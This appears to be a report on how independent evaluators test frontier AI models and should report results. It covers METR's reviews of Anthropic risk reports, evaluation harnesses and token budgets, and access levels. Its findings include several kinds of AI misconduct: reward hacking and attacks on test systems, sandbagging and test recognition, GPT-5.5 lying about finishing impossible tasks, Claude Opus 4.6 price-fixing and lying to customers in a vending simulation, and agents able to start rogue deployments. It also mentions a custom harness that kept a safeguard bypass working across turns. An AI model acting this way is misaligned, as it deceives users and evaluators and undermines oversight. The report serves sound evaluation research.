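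OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR still included its complaint about the thresholds. A useful summary would say that OpenAI acted on most of the urgent advice, that it had limited the review to what it could do in 14 business days, and that its pass mark remained private. "OpenAI adopted nine of 17 recommendations" is a poor summary because it gives urgent and minor advice the same weight.

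### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue from its own evidence that catastrophic risk from its models is low. METR has reviewed several of these arguments, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR has repeatedly agreed with the conclusion without thinking that Anthropic had established it.

The clearest case is METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey on internal use of its models. METR criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions, and found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion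 based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

Two months earlier, METR had agreed that the risk of a catastrophe caused by the same model's misaligned actions (ones its developers don't intend) was "very low but not negligible". It found several of the supporting claims weak. Its main disagreement was about Anthropic's tests for misalignment, because the model might behave better when it recognises a test, and because the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable to consider, but it isn't evidence of the quality of Anthropic's argument, and nobody could have used it to decide whether to release the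 model.

METR also used its own measurements in that review, including an estimate of the model's time horizon and preliminary results from evaluations it had not released (METR, 2026). Its conclusion therefore rested partly on its judgement of Anthropic's method and partly on results from its own. A report that combines the two should state which conclusions depend on which evidence.

A review can also change the document under review. In the 2025 pilot, METR followed up on Anthropic's arguments and obtained more non-public evidence, and both the risk report and the review went through several revisions. In March 2026 and again in May, METR published two reviews, one of the version it had first received and one of a revised version, and recommended that readers use the first. This is a good habit, because the later reviews alone wouldn't have shown readers how strong Anthropic's case was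 before METR helped to improve it.

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the argument as eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Most of the others concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether Anthropic could limit the harm if they were. The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

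The reason for METR's agreement matters. If good safeguards kept the risk low, the conclusion might carry over to the next model, but if the models' limited ability kept it low, the conclusion gets weaker with every more capable model. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. "METR agrees that the risk is low" would be true of the models Anthropic had in July 2026 but misleading if repeated about their successors.

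Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and did not have the closer access that Anthropic later gave METR. But the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

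METR had far more information when it reviewed a different section of the same August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had given METR extensive non-public data for its wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

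Better access may explain why METR could challenge Anthropic on this point, but the October and November reviews covered different subjects, so comparing them doesn't prove it. Even with all that data, METR was assessing whether the models had crossed a threshold that Anthropic set. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. An outside reviewer can correctly judge whether a model has crossed a threshold even if the threshold is in the wrong place.

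### When the developer's method is the better one

Developers have some good arguments for setting at least part of a test, rather than leaving the whole method to the evaluator.

One reason is equipment, which OpenAI cited for running the gpt-oss experiments itself. That justifies having the developer run an experiment, but not letting it make all the decisions. An evaluator can specify an experiment that runs on the developer's computers, and it certainly doesn't need its own computers to propose a pass mark.

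Developers also know their models better than outside evaluators do. In a long task, a model can lose track of what it has already done. Some harnesses deal with this by "compaction", which keeps the relevant information as the record of the work grows. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated hacking exercises when the harness used compaction. An evaluator who didn't know this could have built a reasonable-looking harness without it and understated how dangerous the model is. Ignoring the developer's advice in a test for dangerous abilities can therefore produce the low score that a self-interested developer would want.

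Comparability is a weaker argument for following the developer's method. A developer that runs the same test on every new model can show how its models are changing, which an evaluator can't do by inventing a new test each time. But an evaluator can keep a test fixed too, as METR does with its time horizons. When METR moved to different evaluation software, it reported the change and retested models with the new software. Its estimates also cover models from several companies, which a developer's private test usually does not.

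OpenAI's request for a baseline in Codex relies on both of the last two arguments. OpenAI calls Codex a "common floor" and objects to tests that use only a stripped-down interface. This is a reasonable minimum. It is likely to raise scores for dangerous abilities, so it is hard to see it as an attempt to look safe. Evaluators can also still add a stronger harness of their own.

Evaluators may not have time to do so. One as short of time as SecureBio was with Astra may run only the minimum, the Codex baseline. That would seriously weaken tests of safeguards, because determined attackers build their own tools. UK AISI's custom harness for GPT-5.5 maintained a method of bypassing the safeguards from one turn to the next and reused it across OpenAI's malicious test requests. An evaluator who ran only a standard Codex session would not have tested the same attack.

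OpenAI also suggests that evaluators could use the open-source version of Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. The case for this is much weaker, because Codex could handicap other companies' models, much as Anthropic's harness for Claude handicapped OpenAI's. OpenAI accepts that a standard harness can understate a model's abilities, and it allows for a fixed set of harnesses instead. An evaluator comparing companies would do better to run every model both in its own developer's harness and in a shared one, and to publish both scores.

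The same goes for a test of a single OpenAI model. If it scores 48% in Codex and 57% in the evaluator's own harness, the 57% is the better evidence of what the model can do, provided a repeat run confirms it, since the higher of two scores is likely to be partly due to luck. If the scores are reversed, the evaluator's harness was probably lowering the model's score, and OpenAI was right to ask for the baseline.

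## Reporting tests that the evaluator designed

The firm that ran the developer's 100 return trips could decline to comment on the choice of bookings, but an evaluator that writes its own test is responsible for the quality of that test. Its independence does not correct unfair tasks or a faulty harness.

### What the evaluator's authorship adds

The main benefit is that an evaluator can ask questions the developer did not. In early 2026 METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. A developer testing one new product against its own safety policy has no particular reason to ask that question. The companies gave METR their most capable internal models for the exercise, which METR designed to be repeated periodically, whether or not a release is due. METR's *Frontier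 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

Evaluators also find things they weren't looking for. Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. Andon mainly wanted to measure ability, and the model did very well, but it also fixed prices with competitors and lied to customers about refunds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes these findings and adds that Andon's prompt told the model to do what it takes to maximise profits. Anthropic isn't certain how much that instruction mattered. A report on such a test should quote the prompt next to the finding, because the evaluator chose the prompt as well as the test.

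An evaluator can also set its own pass mark. METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two dangers that METR itself had named: that such models might automate AI research, or replicate and operate outside human control. It judged the model a low-risk improvement on GPT-5.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. METR designed the test, but it trusted none of its own three time-horizon estimates, so it based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Readers need to see beside the conclusion that OpenAI supplied the threshold and part of the evidence, since the words "independent evaluation" suggest otherwise.

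### Scoring that depends on judgement

When METR excluded successes that came from cheating, which OpenAI calls reward hacking, GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6, so more than half of the original figure depended on how reviewers judged individual runs.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the model's time horizon. METR runs the model six times on each task. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, which several people then check and rescore where necessary. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a human expert needs for the task. The time horizon is the expert time at which the curve crosses 50%.

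Reviewers can be too lenient because they miss some cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the UK institute checked for cheating attempted it in some of its hacking tests. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the system running the test. The institute found these attempts with an automatic monitor and describes its figures as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss some. Asking the models could not replace the monitor, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

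Reviewers can also be too strict. A model that extracts hidden source code has shown some skill, even if it isn't the skill the task was supposed to measure. In a test for dangerous abilities, METR's standard rule of counting cheating as failure produces the most reassuring number, so an evaluator's judgement is not always cautious.

Discarding the disputed runs doesn't solve this. When METR did so for GPT-5.6 Sol, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Without those results, very different curves fit the remaining data about equally well, and they reach 50% success at very different task lengths. The standard rule gave a narrower interval of 5 to 40 hours, but METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

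The tasks themselves may be faulty. In January, METR (2026) removed or changed some tasks that had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy opportunities to cheat, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. In March it corrected a mistake in its statistical method. These corrections are to METR's credit. It also publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can look for further errors.

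A report on a result like GPT-5.4's should give the figure before and after the review, and explain why the reviewers disqualified some runs. A reader who sees only "6 hours" can't tell that a more lenient reviewer might have published "9 hours".

### Budgets that run out too early

In the UK institute's hacking exercise, the larger token budget improved performance by up to 59%. An evaluator that had stopped at 10 million tokens would have understated what the models could do, even with excellent tasks and perfect scoring.

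A token budget that is too small mainly lowers scores on the longest tasks, because it cuts them off while short tasks still get a full attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time the task would take a skilled person. Judging by the institute's fitted curves, a task that takes a person twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. One of the institute's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model managed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed in a test capped at 10 million.

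The token limit can change the headline result a great deal. For the best models the institute tested, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens moved the estimated time horizon on narrow hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. (This time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, so it isn't comparable with METR's 50% figures.) Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the upward trend across the past year's models was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. An evaluator that keeps the same token limit for years to make its results comparable may therefore understate how fast models are improving.

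More tokens do not raise scores on every test. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. The institute recommends publishing the whole curve of score against budget, which lets readers see whether the score had stopped rising.

The curve also gives some idea of what an attack would cost. GPT-5.5 broke into the 20-hour network in one of ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens, so it used up to a billion tokens for one success. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost per success when evaluators make repeated attempts. That is good advice, because at a 10% success rate a criminal who can afford a hundred attempts is more likely to break in than one who can afford a single attempt.

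### Models that recognise the test

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Apollo created a scenario indicating to the model that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove the ability being tested or block the release. In the test with an incentive to score below 50%, GPT-5.5 answered 99.6% of the questions correctly.

That result is excellent on its own, but it may mean either that the model had no tendency to sandbag or that it behaved well because it recognised the test. OpenAI also reports that in 52% of the samples from this condition, the model's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment. In some, the model called it a "sandbagging/deception eval". The figure was 0% in the comparison condition, which had no incentive to do badly. This suggests that the incentive itself led the model to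 recognise the test.

Even if all the wrong answers (0.4% of samples) came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of recognition, the model was right in at least 1 − 0.004/0.48, or about 99.2%, of those. So it did not sandbag when it seemed unaware of the test either. This is fairly reassuring, provided a model that recognises a test usually says so.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. When the UK institute tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. Yet when shown a real conversation and a simulated one, Opus 4.6 identified the simulated one 80% of the time, more often than the earlier models, which did so 62% and 72% of the time. For another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and found unspoken recognition at a rate of 6.5%,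 compared with 0.8% for recognition in writing. Forkast, a news site, quotes Apollo's warning about GPT-5.6 Sol that a lower rate of written recognition may only mean "that this awareness is less visible to evaluators".

An experiment with OpenAI's o3 also gives direct evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes how researchers edited the model's reasoning. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. The result applies to one model in one set of scenarios, but in those scenarios an ordinary test would have made o3 look better behaved than it was.

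Bad behaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Apollo also gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. The model is unlikely to have lied because it recognised the test, since recognising a test would normally be a reason to behave better.

Apollo decided that it could not interpret its results for Claude Opus 4.6. In preliminary testing it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often wrote that it recognised the tests. Apollo expected better experiments to take a long time, so it declined to give a formal assessment and co-wrote a statement that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6". This was probably the right decision, and few evaluators publish statements that are so unhelpful to a developer's announcement. The statement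 would be more useful if it included how often the model recognised the tests, because without that figure readers can't tell why Apollo issued an assessment of GPT-5.5 but not of Opus 4.6.

### What the developer still controls

Developers affect even tests they had no part in writing, because they decide which version of the model the evaluator gets and for how long. Apollo received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January, twelve days before Anthropic published the system card, and a different version on 26 January. The UK institute had three working days with an early snapshot, and later took the sensible precaution of confirming that its findings also appeared representative of the final model.

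Three days is very little time for an evaluation. METR says that a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, including the review for cheating. A shortage of time also limits the number of attempts, which matters when success is rare. If GPT-5.5's true chance of breaking into the 20-hour network was 10%, the chance that every attempt failed would have been about 35% with ten attempts (0.9¹⁰) and 73% with three. An evaluator with time for only three attempts could easily have reported that the model was unable to do it.

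The developer also decides how much information to share. If a model fails to answer a dangerous question, the evaluator may need to read the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to find out whether the model lacked the knowledge or was following an instruction to refuse. Some tests also require access to the model's reasoning. The UK institute left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating because it did not have full access to their reasoning.

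### Access levels and the errors they affect

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposed three levels for describing an evaluator's access to a model. Black-box access lets the evaluator send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token, and the ability to retrain the model on the evaluator's own data. White-box access is full access to the internals, including the activations, the numbers a model computes as it produces an answer.

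| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including written reasoning and versions without refusals or filters | Minimal, such as the system prompt and general statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as a detailed description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
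| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, or release decisions that depend on the result |

Shallow access can cause a false negative, where the evaluator misses a dangerous ability that the model has. Suppose a model gives a usable answer to a dangerous question once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator with black-box access who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer (0.999¹⁰⁰). An evaluator who can read the token probabilities may be able to estimate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for it to appear. With deeper access, an evaluator can also retrain the model, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't reach, or read its activations, which may show that it has recognised a test when its written reasoning doesn't mention it.

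Limited time, access or information can also cause a false positive, in which the evaluator overestimates the danger. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with more time and context can rerun tests and interpret them better. Without the time or the transcripts to check for reward hacking, an evaluator might have published the 13-hour result for GPT-5.4. An evaluator who tests a version without safeguards and knows little about the released product may also overstate what an ordinary user could do with that product.

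Developers have reasons to limit access. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a leaked method of getting past the safeguards would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage these risks and can already provide AL2. During a test as long as 20 days, the developer may also change the model so much that the results no longer apply to the version it releases.

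The levels are a useful vocabulary, but they are based on published literature and discussions with experts, not on an experiment that gave evaluators different access to the same model. They therefore don't show how much less often an AL2 test goes wrong than an AL1 test. Many real tests also fall below the lowest level. The UK institute's three days with Opus 4.6, for example, would miss the AL1 standard for time, however good its access was otherwise. Reporting the access, information and time separately is better than giving a single level.

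Apollo also demands that outside evaluators get whatever access the developer's own testers relied on. Apollo would benefit from this, but the argument is sound. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test recognition in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. An outside evaluator without access to the model's internals cannot run the same check, so the developer's test may be better on this question.

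### How to word the result

If performance was still rising when the test ended, the report should call the score a lower bound and state the harness and budget. The UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* does this well. It says the model is "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access. Those conditions are as important as the capability itself, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

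The label "lower bound" is wrong if the evaluator hasn't checked for cheating. A model that earned a third of its successes by finding the answers may have a score that is too high, even if the score was still rising. The label is also unnecessary where the score had clearly stopped rising, as on HealthBench, although a better harness might still raise it.

When a test finds nothing, the report should say "not found under these conditions" and name the conditions, instead of calling the ability or behaviour absent. For example, Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The institute explains that the model got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so the failure doesn't necessarily show that it is bad at attacking industrial equipment. For Opus 4.6, the institute wrote that it found no sabotage of research "on our task suite", but that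 the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

The flight agent's harder test had 100 bookings with three attempts each. Even if the agent never bought a ticket without the customer's approval in those 300 attempts, the test can't confidently rule out a rate of just under 1%. If the attempts are independent, an agent that buys without approval 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of the same result (0.99³⁰⁰). For an airline with 100,000 bookings a month, a rate just under 1% would mean hundreds of unauthorised purchases a month. This also assumes that the agent behaves the same way with real customers as it does in a test.

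Comparisons with earlier models need care too. Apollo concluded that it "did not find evidence" that GPT-5.5 poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. This is accurate, but a series of such findings could hide a gradual change. The share of samples in which the model's reasoning showed signs of recognising an alignment test nearly doubled in two modest steps, from 11.7% for GPT-5.3 Codex to 17.3% for GPT-5.4 and 22.1% for GPT-5.5. The one-line summary for GPT-5.5 on Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page gives the reassuring conclusion but omits the 52%, which even the shortest summary should include.

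The report should state what access the evaluator asked for but did not get, and what the evaluator could not check as a result. The report should distinguish this from access the evaluator never requested, since the developer isn't to blame for that. An evaluator that hopes to test the developer's next model may be reluctant to publish such a statement, which is a good reason to include one in every report.

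For the flight agent, the evaluator could write: "The agent completed 51 of our 100 bookings in all three attempts. Its score was still rising at our limit of two million tokens per attempt, so 51 is a lower bound for these bookings in this harness. We saw no unauthorised purchases in 300 attempts. We asked to read the agent's reasoning and the developer refused, so we could not check whether the agent recognised that it was being tested."

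## Describing the test so that readers can interpret the score

An airline can conclude little from a score of "51 of 100 bookings" until it knows what the bookings were, which version of the agent attempted them and how hard the evaluator tried to get the agent to perform well. Several organisations have published lists of what a report should contain. The lists overlap a lot, and most of their differences come from the kind of test each was written for.

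OpenAI's May 2026 playbook mainly covers agents and their harnesses. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) that look for dangerous chemical and biological abilities. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on the circumstances of a test, such as who ran it and with what resources. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the government department ISED, sets out the minimum information that evaluators of every kind should share.

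*Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated tests, in which software or another model grades the answers. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft American guide to the same kind of test. *Best Practice* does not cover attacks on safeguards or tests of how a model tends to behave, and it refers evaluators of agents to other guides, including NIST's. So it was not written for METR's time horizons, Apollo's sandbagging test or UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5, although many of its practices would suit them.

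### The claim and the tasks

All these lists include the test's purpose. OpenAI's version is the most specific because it distinguishes three kinds of claim and matches each to a harness.

| Claim | Suitable harness | What to report with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model can do tasks of this kind | The strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget a capable user would have | Harness, tools, elicitation advice, tokens, cost, time, and why the set-up is a fair proxy for the ability |
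| Comparison: one model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed group of harnesses chosen in advance | The shared set-up, cost and known limitations |
| Safeguards: the protections withstand a particular kind of attacker | A set-up built for the strongest attack that such an attacker could credibly mount | The behaviour tested, the safeguards in place, the attack strategy, harness and effort allowed |

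A score that supports one of these claims may not support another. The flight agent's 51 is decent evidence of what the agent can do in a good harness. It doesn't show that the agent is better than a rival that scored 45 in a harness built for it, since the harnesses may explain the gap. OpenAI recommends that the evaluator label this a "system-to-system" comparison. A safeguard test with too small a budget misses attacks that a determined expert would find, while one with too large a budget overstates the danger from people who could never get those resources.

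The network, following NIST, is a little more flexible about comparisons. It wants every model graded identically, but lets evaluators tailor the prompts to each model when they want to know the best each can do. This is reasonable as long as evaluators disclose this in the report, because readers will otherwise assume that the models got the same prompts.

OpenAI's table has no row for tests of misaligned behaviour, and a footnote in the playbook leaves open how to run them. So Apollo's sandbagging test and Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation don't fit any of the three claims. For such tests, ISED's request for the "context of use" is more helpful. The evaluator should say whether the test represents an ordinary user, a specialist or a criminal, and whether that person asks once or rephrases the same request hundreds of times.

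McCaslin and colleagues go further and ask evaluators to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the ability being tested. The flight agent's evaluator could write that a score below 80 rules out unsupervised use, but that a score above 80 doesn't establish that it is safe, because the test has no customers who lie about their age to get a cheaper fare. McCaslin and colleagues also want evaluators to state what evidence would disprove their conclusion and to predict how models will perform in the near future. Few evaluators will want to make public predictions, but these let readers check later whether the evaluator understood what the test measured.

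McCaslin and colleagues ask for the number of test items, their format, and one example with the model's response. OpenAI asks only for enough detail to show which skills the tasks test. An example is worth requiring because a phrase such as "complex multi-leg bookings" could describe many different tasks. ISED also asks whether the tasks are public, when they were written, and in what languages. The date matters for questions such as ISED's example, "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?", because a correct answer may be marked wrong if the answer key is out of date.

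Readers can't tell from a benchmark's name alone what the tasks were. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed the laboratory test ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. That probably improved the test, but anyone who compared o3's score with another model's multiple-choice score would underrate o3. A report that uses another group's benchmark should list every change, including any dropped tasks.

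### The system, the budget and the elicitation

Every list covers which model the evaluator tested. OpenAI's also covers the reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards. The International Network adds the company that served the model, which matters when several companies host it. A host may allow a shorter input or store the model's numbers less precisely to save money, and either can make the same model perform worse.

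To catch such faults, the network advises evaluators to compare a small trial run with the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference. This is a good way to find a broken set-up, but an evaluator that looks for mistakes only when the scores differ will miss errors that make them match, which biases its results towards the developer's. The evaluator should therefore report what it changed after the comparison. Ideally, it would look just as hard for mistakes when the scores match.

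Staufer and colleagues suggest adding the conditions under which a result goes out of date, such as substantial retraining or a change in the system's components. This takes one sentence, which for the flight agent could be "Do not rely on this result if the developer retrains the model or replaces the booking tool."

OpenAI lists the most budget items: turns, tokens, attempts, elapsed time, cost, and the expected cost of a success. Staufer and colleagues focus on the evaluator's own budget of time, computing power and funding. A report needs to include both, because a model may have had a generous 100 million tokens per attempt while the evaluator had only three days to notice that the tasks were faulty.

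Evaluators and developers have often left the evaluator's access and resources out of their reports. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports published between 2023 and early 2025, and found that 13 contained nothing on the subject and none covered it fully. The scores measured disclosure, not the quality of the test, so a report could earn full marks for review by disclosing that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

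OpenAI asks for the elicitation choices that produced the reported result. The network also asks for the settings that the evaluator tried and discarded, with the reasons. This longer record is much more useful because it shows how much room the evaluator had to choose a convenient score.

The network also wants evaluators to use different tasks for tuning and for the final score. It suggests looking closely at two to five tasks first, then using 70–80% of the tasks to improve the prompts and settings, and keeping 20–30% for the final run. If evaluators tune and score on the same tasks, the prompts may suit only those tasks, and the score may overstate how well the model would do on new ones. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

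This rule makes scores from small tests much less precise. If the flight agent's evaluator kept only 25 of its 100 bookings for the final run, the margin of error on a score near 50% would double, from about ±10 percentage points to about ±20. The network accepts that its percentages are only a starting point and that the absolute number of tasks matters more. An evaluator with 100 good tasks would probably do better to write some rougher ones for tuning than to tune on 75 of the good ones.

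### Scoring and uncertainty

If people graded the answers, McCaslin and colleagues want the report to say who the graders were, how they worked and how often they agreed. If a model graded them, the report should identify the model and say whether anyone compared its grades with a person's. ISED would also have the report include the grader's instructions. If a report doesn't say whether anyone checked the grader, readers can't rule out mistakes like those OpenAI's grader made with Claude's tactful refusals.

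The evaluator should also say how it counted refusals. OpenAI asks for the number of samples they affected, because a model that scores 40% on a 100-task test could have tried the other 60 tasks and failed, or it could have refused all 60 when it would have completed most of them if it had tried.

A comparison with people needs as much care as the score. "Above expert level" could refer to professors given a week or to graduate students paid by the hour. McCaslin and colleagues ask how the testers recruited and motivated the human participants, and how the participants' test differed from the model's. If there was no human comparison, they ask for a reason and another reference point. OpenAI's list doesn't mention human baselines.

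OpenAI's list also omits statistical uncertainty, a more serious gap. ISED wants confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval is 74% to 89%, so a second model that gets 87 right may not be better. The flight agent's score of 51 has an interval of about 41% to 61%.

ISED treats overlapping intervals as a sign that there may be no real difference, but that can be too cautious when both models attempt the same tasks. Suppose two agents score 78 and 87 on the same 100 bookings, and the better agent completes every booking the other does plus nine more. Their intervals, roughly 69–85% and 79–92%, overlap, yet all nine differences favour the better agent. If two equally good agents had different results on nine bookings, all nine would favour the same agent only about once in 256 times (2 × 0.5⁹). An evaluator comparing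 two models should therefore report how many tasks each completed that the other did not.

An interval like this covers only the chance variation in which tasks were included in the test. It doesn't account for errors from a poor harness or a biased grader, and readers will easily mistake a narrow interval for a reliable result. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the number of runs and for results under alternative conditions, which give some idea of how much other choices about the test affect the score. They also ask for any notable disagreement about what the results mean, and how long the developer allowed for interpreting them before release.

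### Checks on validity

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. OpenAI names five hazards: cheating, refusals, contamination (the model has seen the answers or can look them up), broken tasks, and sandbagging. It wants the report to describe how the evaluator looked for each hazard and handled confirmed cases. The network asks for similar checks on automated tests and recommends cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it. McCaslin and colleagues' checklist doesn't include contamination, cheating or models that recognise the test. A report on a long agent test could meet all their criteria and still give a badly inflated score.

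"We checked for cheating" is too vague, because some checks catch more than others. The network recommends comparing automatic monitors with human judgements on a sample, and the report should give the result. For example, people might find ten cheating runs in the sample, of which the monitor caught eight. If the monitor then flags 40 runs in the full test, with no false alarms, it has probably missed about ten more. Without the sample result, readers would take 40 as the total.

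To check for contamination, OpenAI suggests testing whether the model can reproduce details of a task before attempting it. If the model can give the name of an imaginary passenger in booking 12, for example, it has been exposed to the test. This check is better at finding contamination than at excluding it, because a model that can't give the name may still have been trained on the answer.

### Registering the plan before the results

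An evaluator can report all of this truthfully and still mislead if it decides what to include after seeing the results. Carro, Burnell and colleagues try to prevent this in *PREP-Eval* with pre-registration, which medicine and psychology already use. The evaluator registers its goals, design and project plan before it runs the test, then reports the results against that plan when it publishes.

Carro and colleagues let evaluators change the plan by returning to an earlier stage if something turns out to be wrong, but evaluators must document and justify the change. Suppose the flight agent's evaluator registers 100 bookings, three attempts at each, a limit of two million tokens per attempt and a pass mark of 90. After the run, it discovers that booking 37 has no correct answer because it asks for an infant seat on an airline that doesn't carry infants. The evaluator can drop the booking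 if the report gives the reason, says that the evaluator decided this after seeing the results, and includes both scores (51 of 100 and 51 of 99). The change barely affects this score, but if dropping tasks had moved the agent from 88% to 91%, past the pass mark, readers would want to examine those tasks closely.

Pre-registration makes it harder for a developer to report its results selectively. Carro and colleagues point out that a company can report only the benchmarks on which its model does well, or pick the most flattering metric and the weakest rivals for comparison. Recent system cards give very little information about why the developer chose particular benchmarks, or whether it ran others and left them out. If the developer had registered its list of benchmarks in advance, readers could at least see which results were missing.

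Evaluators can also be tempted to report selectively, since an alarming result attracts attention and a mild one may please the developer. Suppose an evaluator checks a well-behaved model for 20 kinds of misconduct, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A report of only that finding would look worrying, but less so to readers who knew the evaluator had planned 20 checks.

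Some of the best findings are unplanned, like the price-fixing in Andon's simulation. An evaluator that pre-registers its test can still publish such findings, but it should say they were unplanned and, if it can, run a new test designed to look for them.

Registering a plan doesn't fix its flaws. A registration that outsiders can't read, like the one OpenAI mentioned to METR, also gives the public little protection. An evaluator with good reasons for secrecy could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and later show the file to someone trusted. This would prove that the plan hadn't changed, but not that the evaluator had registered only one plan.

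The reporting lists differ most on pre-registration. OpenAI's list doesn't mention it, and the closest advice in its playbook is to choose the harnesses for a comparison in advance. McCaslin and colleagues ask whether the author pre-registered the conditions that would disprove the conclusions. The network considers pre-registration best practice, and under its definition evaluators should review and approve the experiments, and even a draft of the results report, before they start setting up the model for testing.

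*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) includes a proposal for evaluators to register a test twice. They would register its design before building it, and their hypotheses, thresholds and decision rules after building it but before running it. The proposal appears in an appendix that lists 32 candidate items for a Delphi study. In such a study, a panel of experts rates proposals over several rounds and sees a summary of the panel's answers between rounds, which shows where they can agree. The list accompanies a review in which two people extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation.

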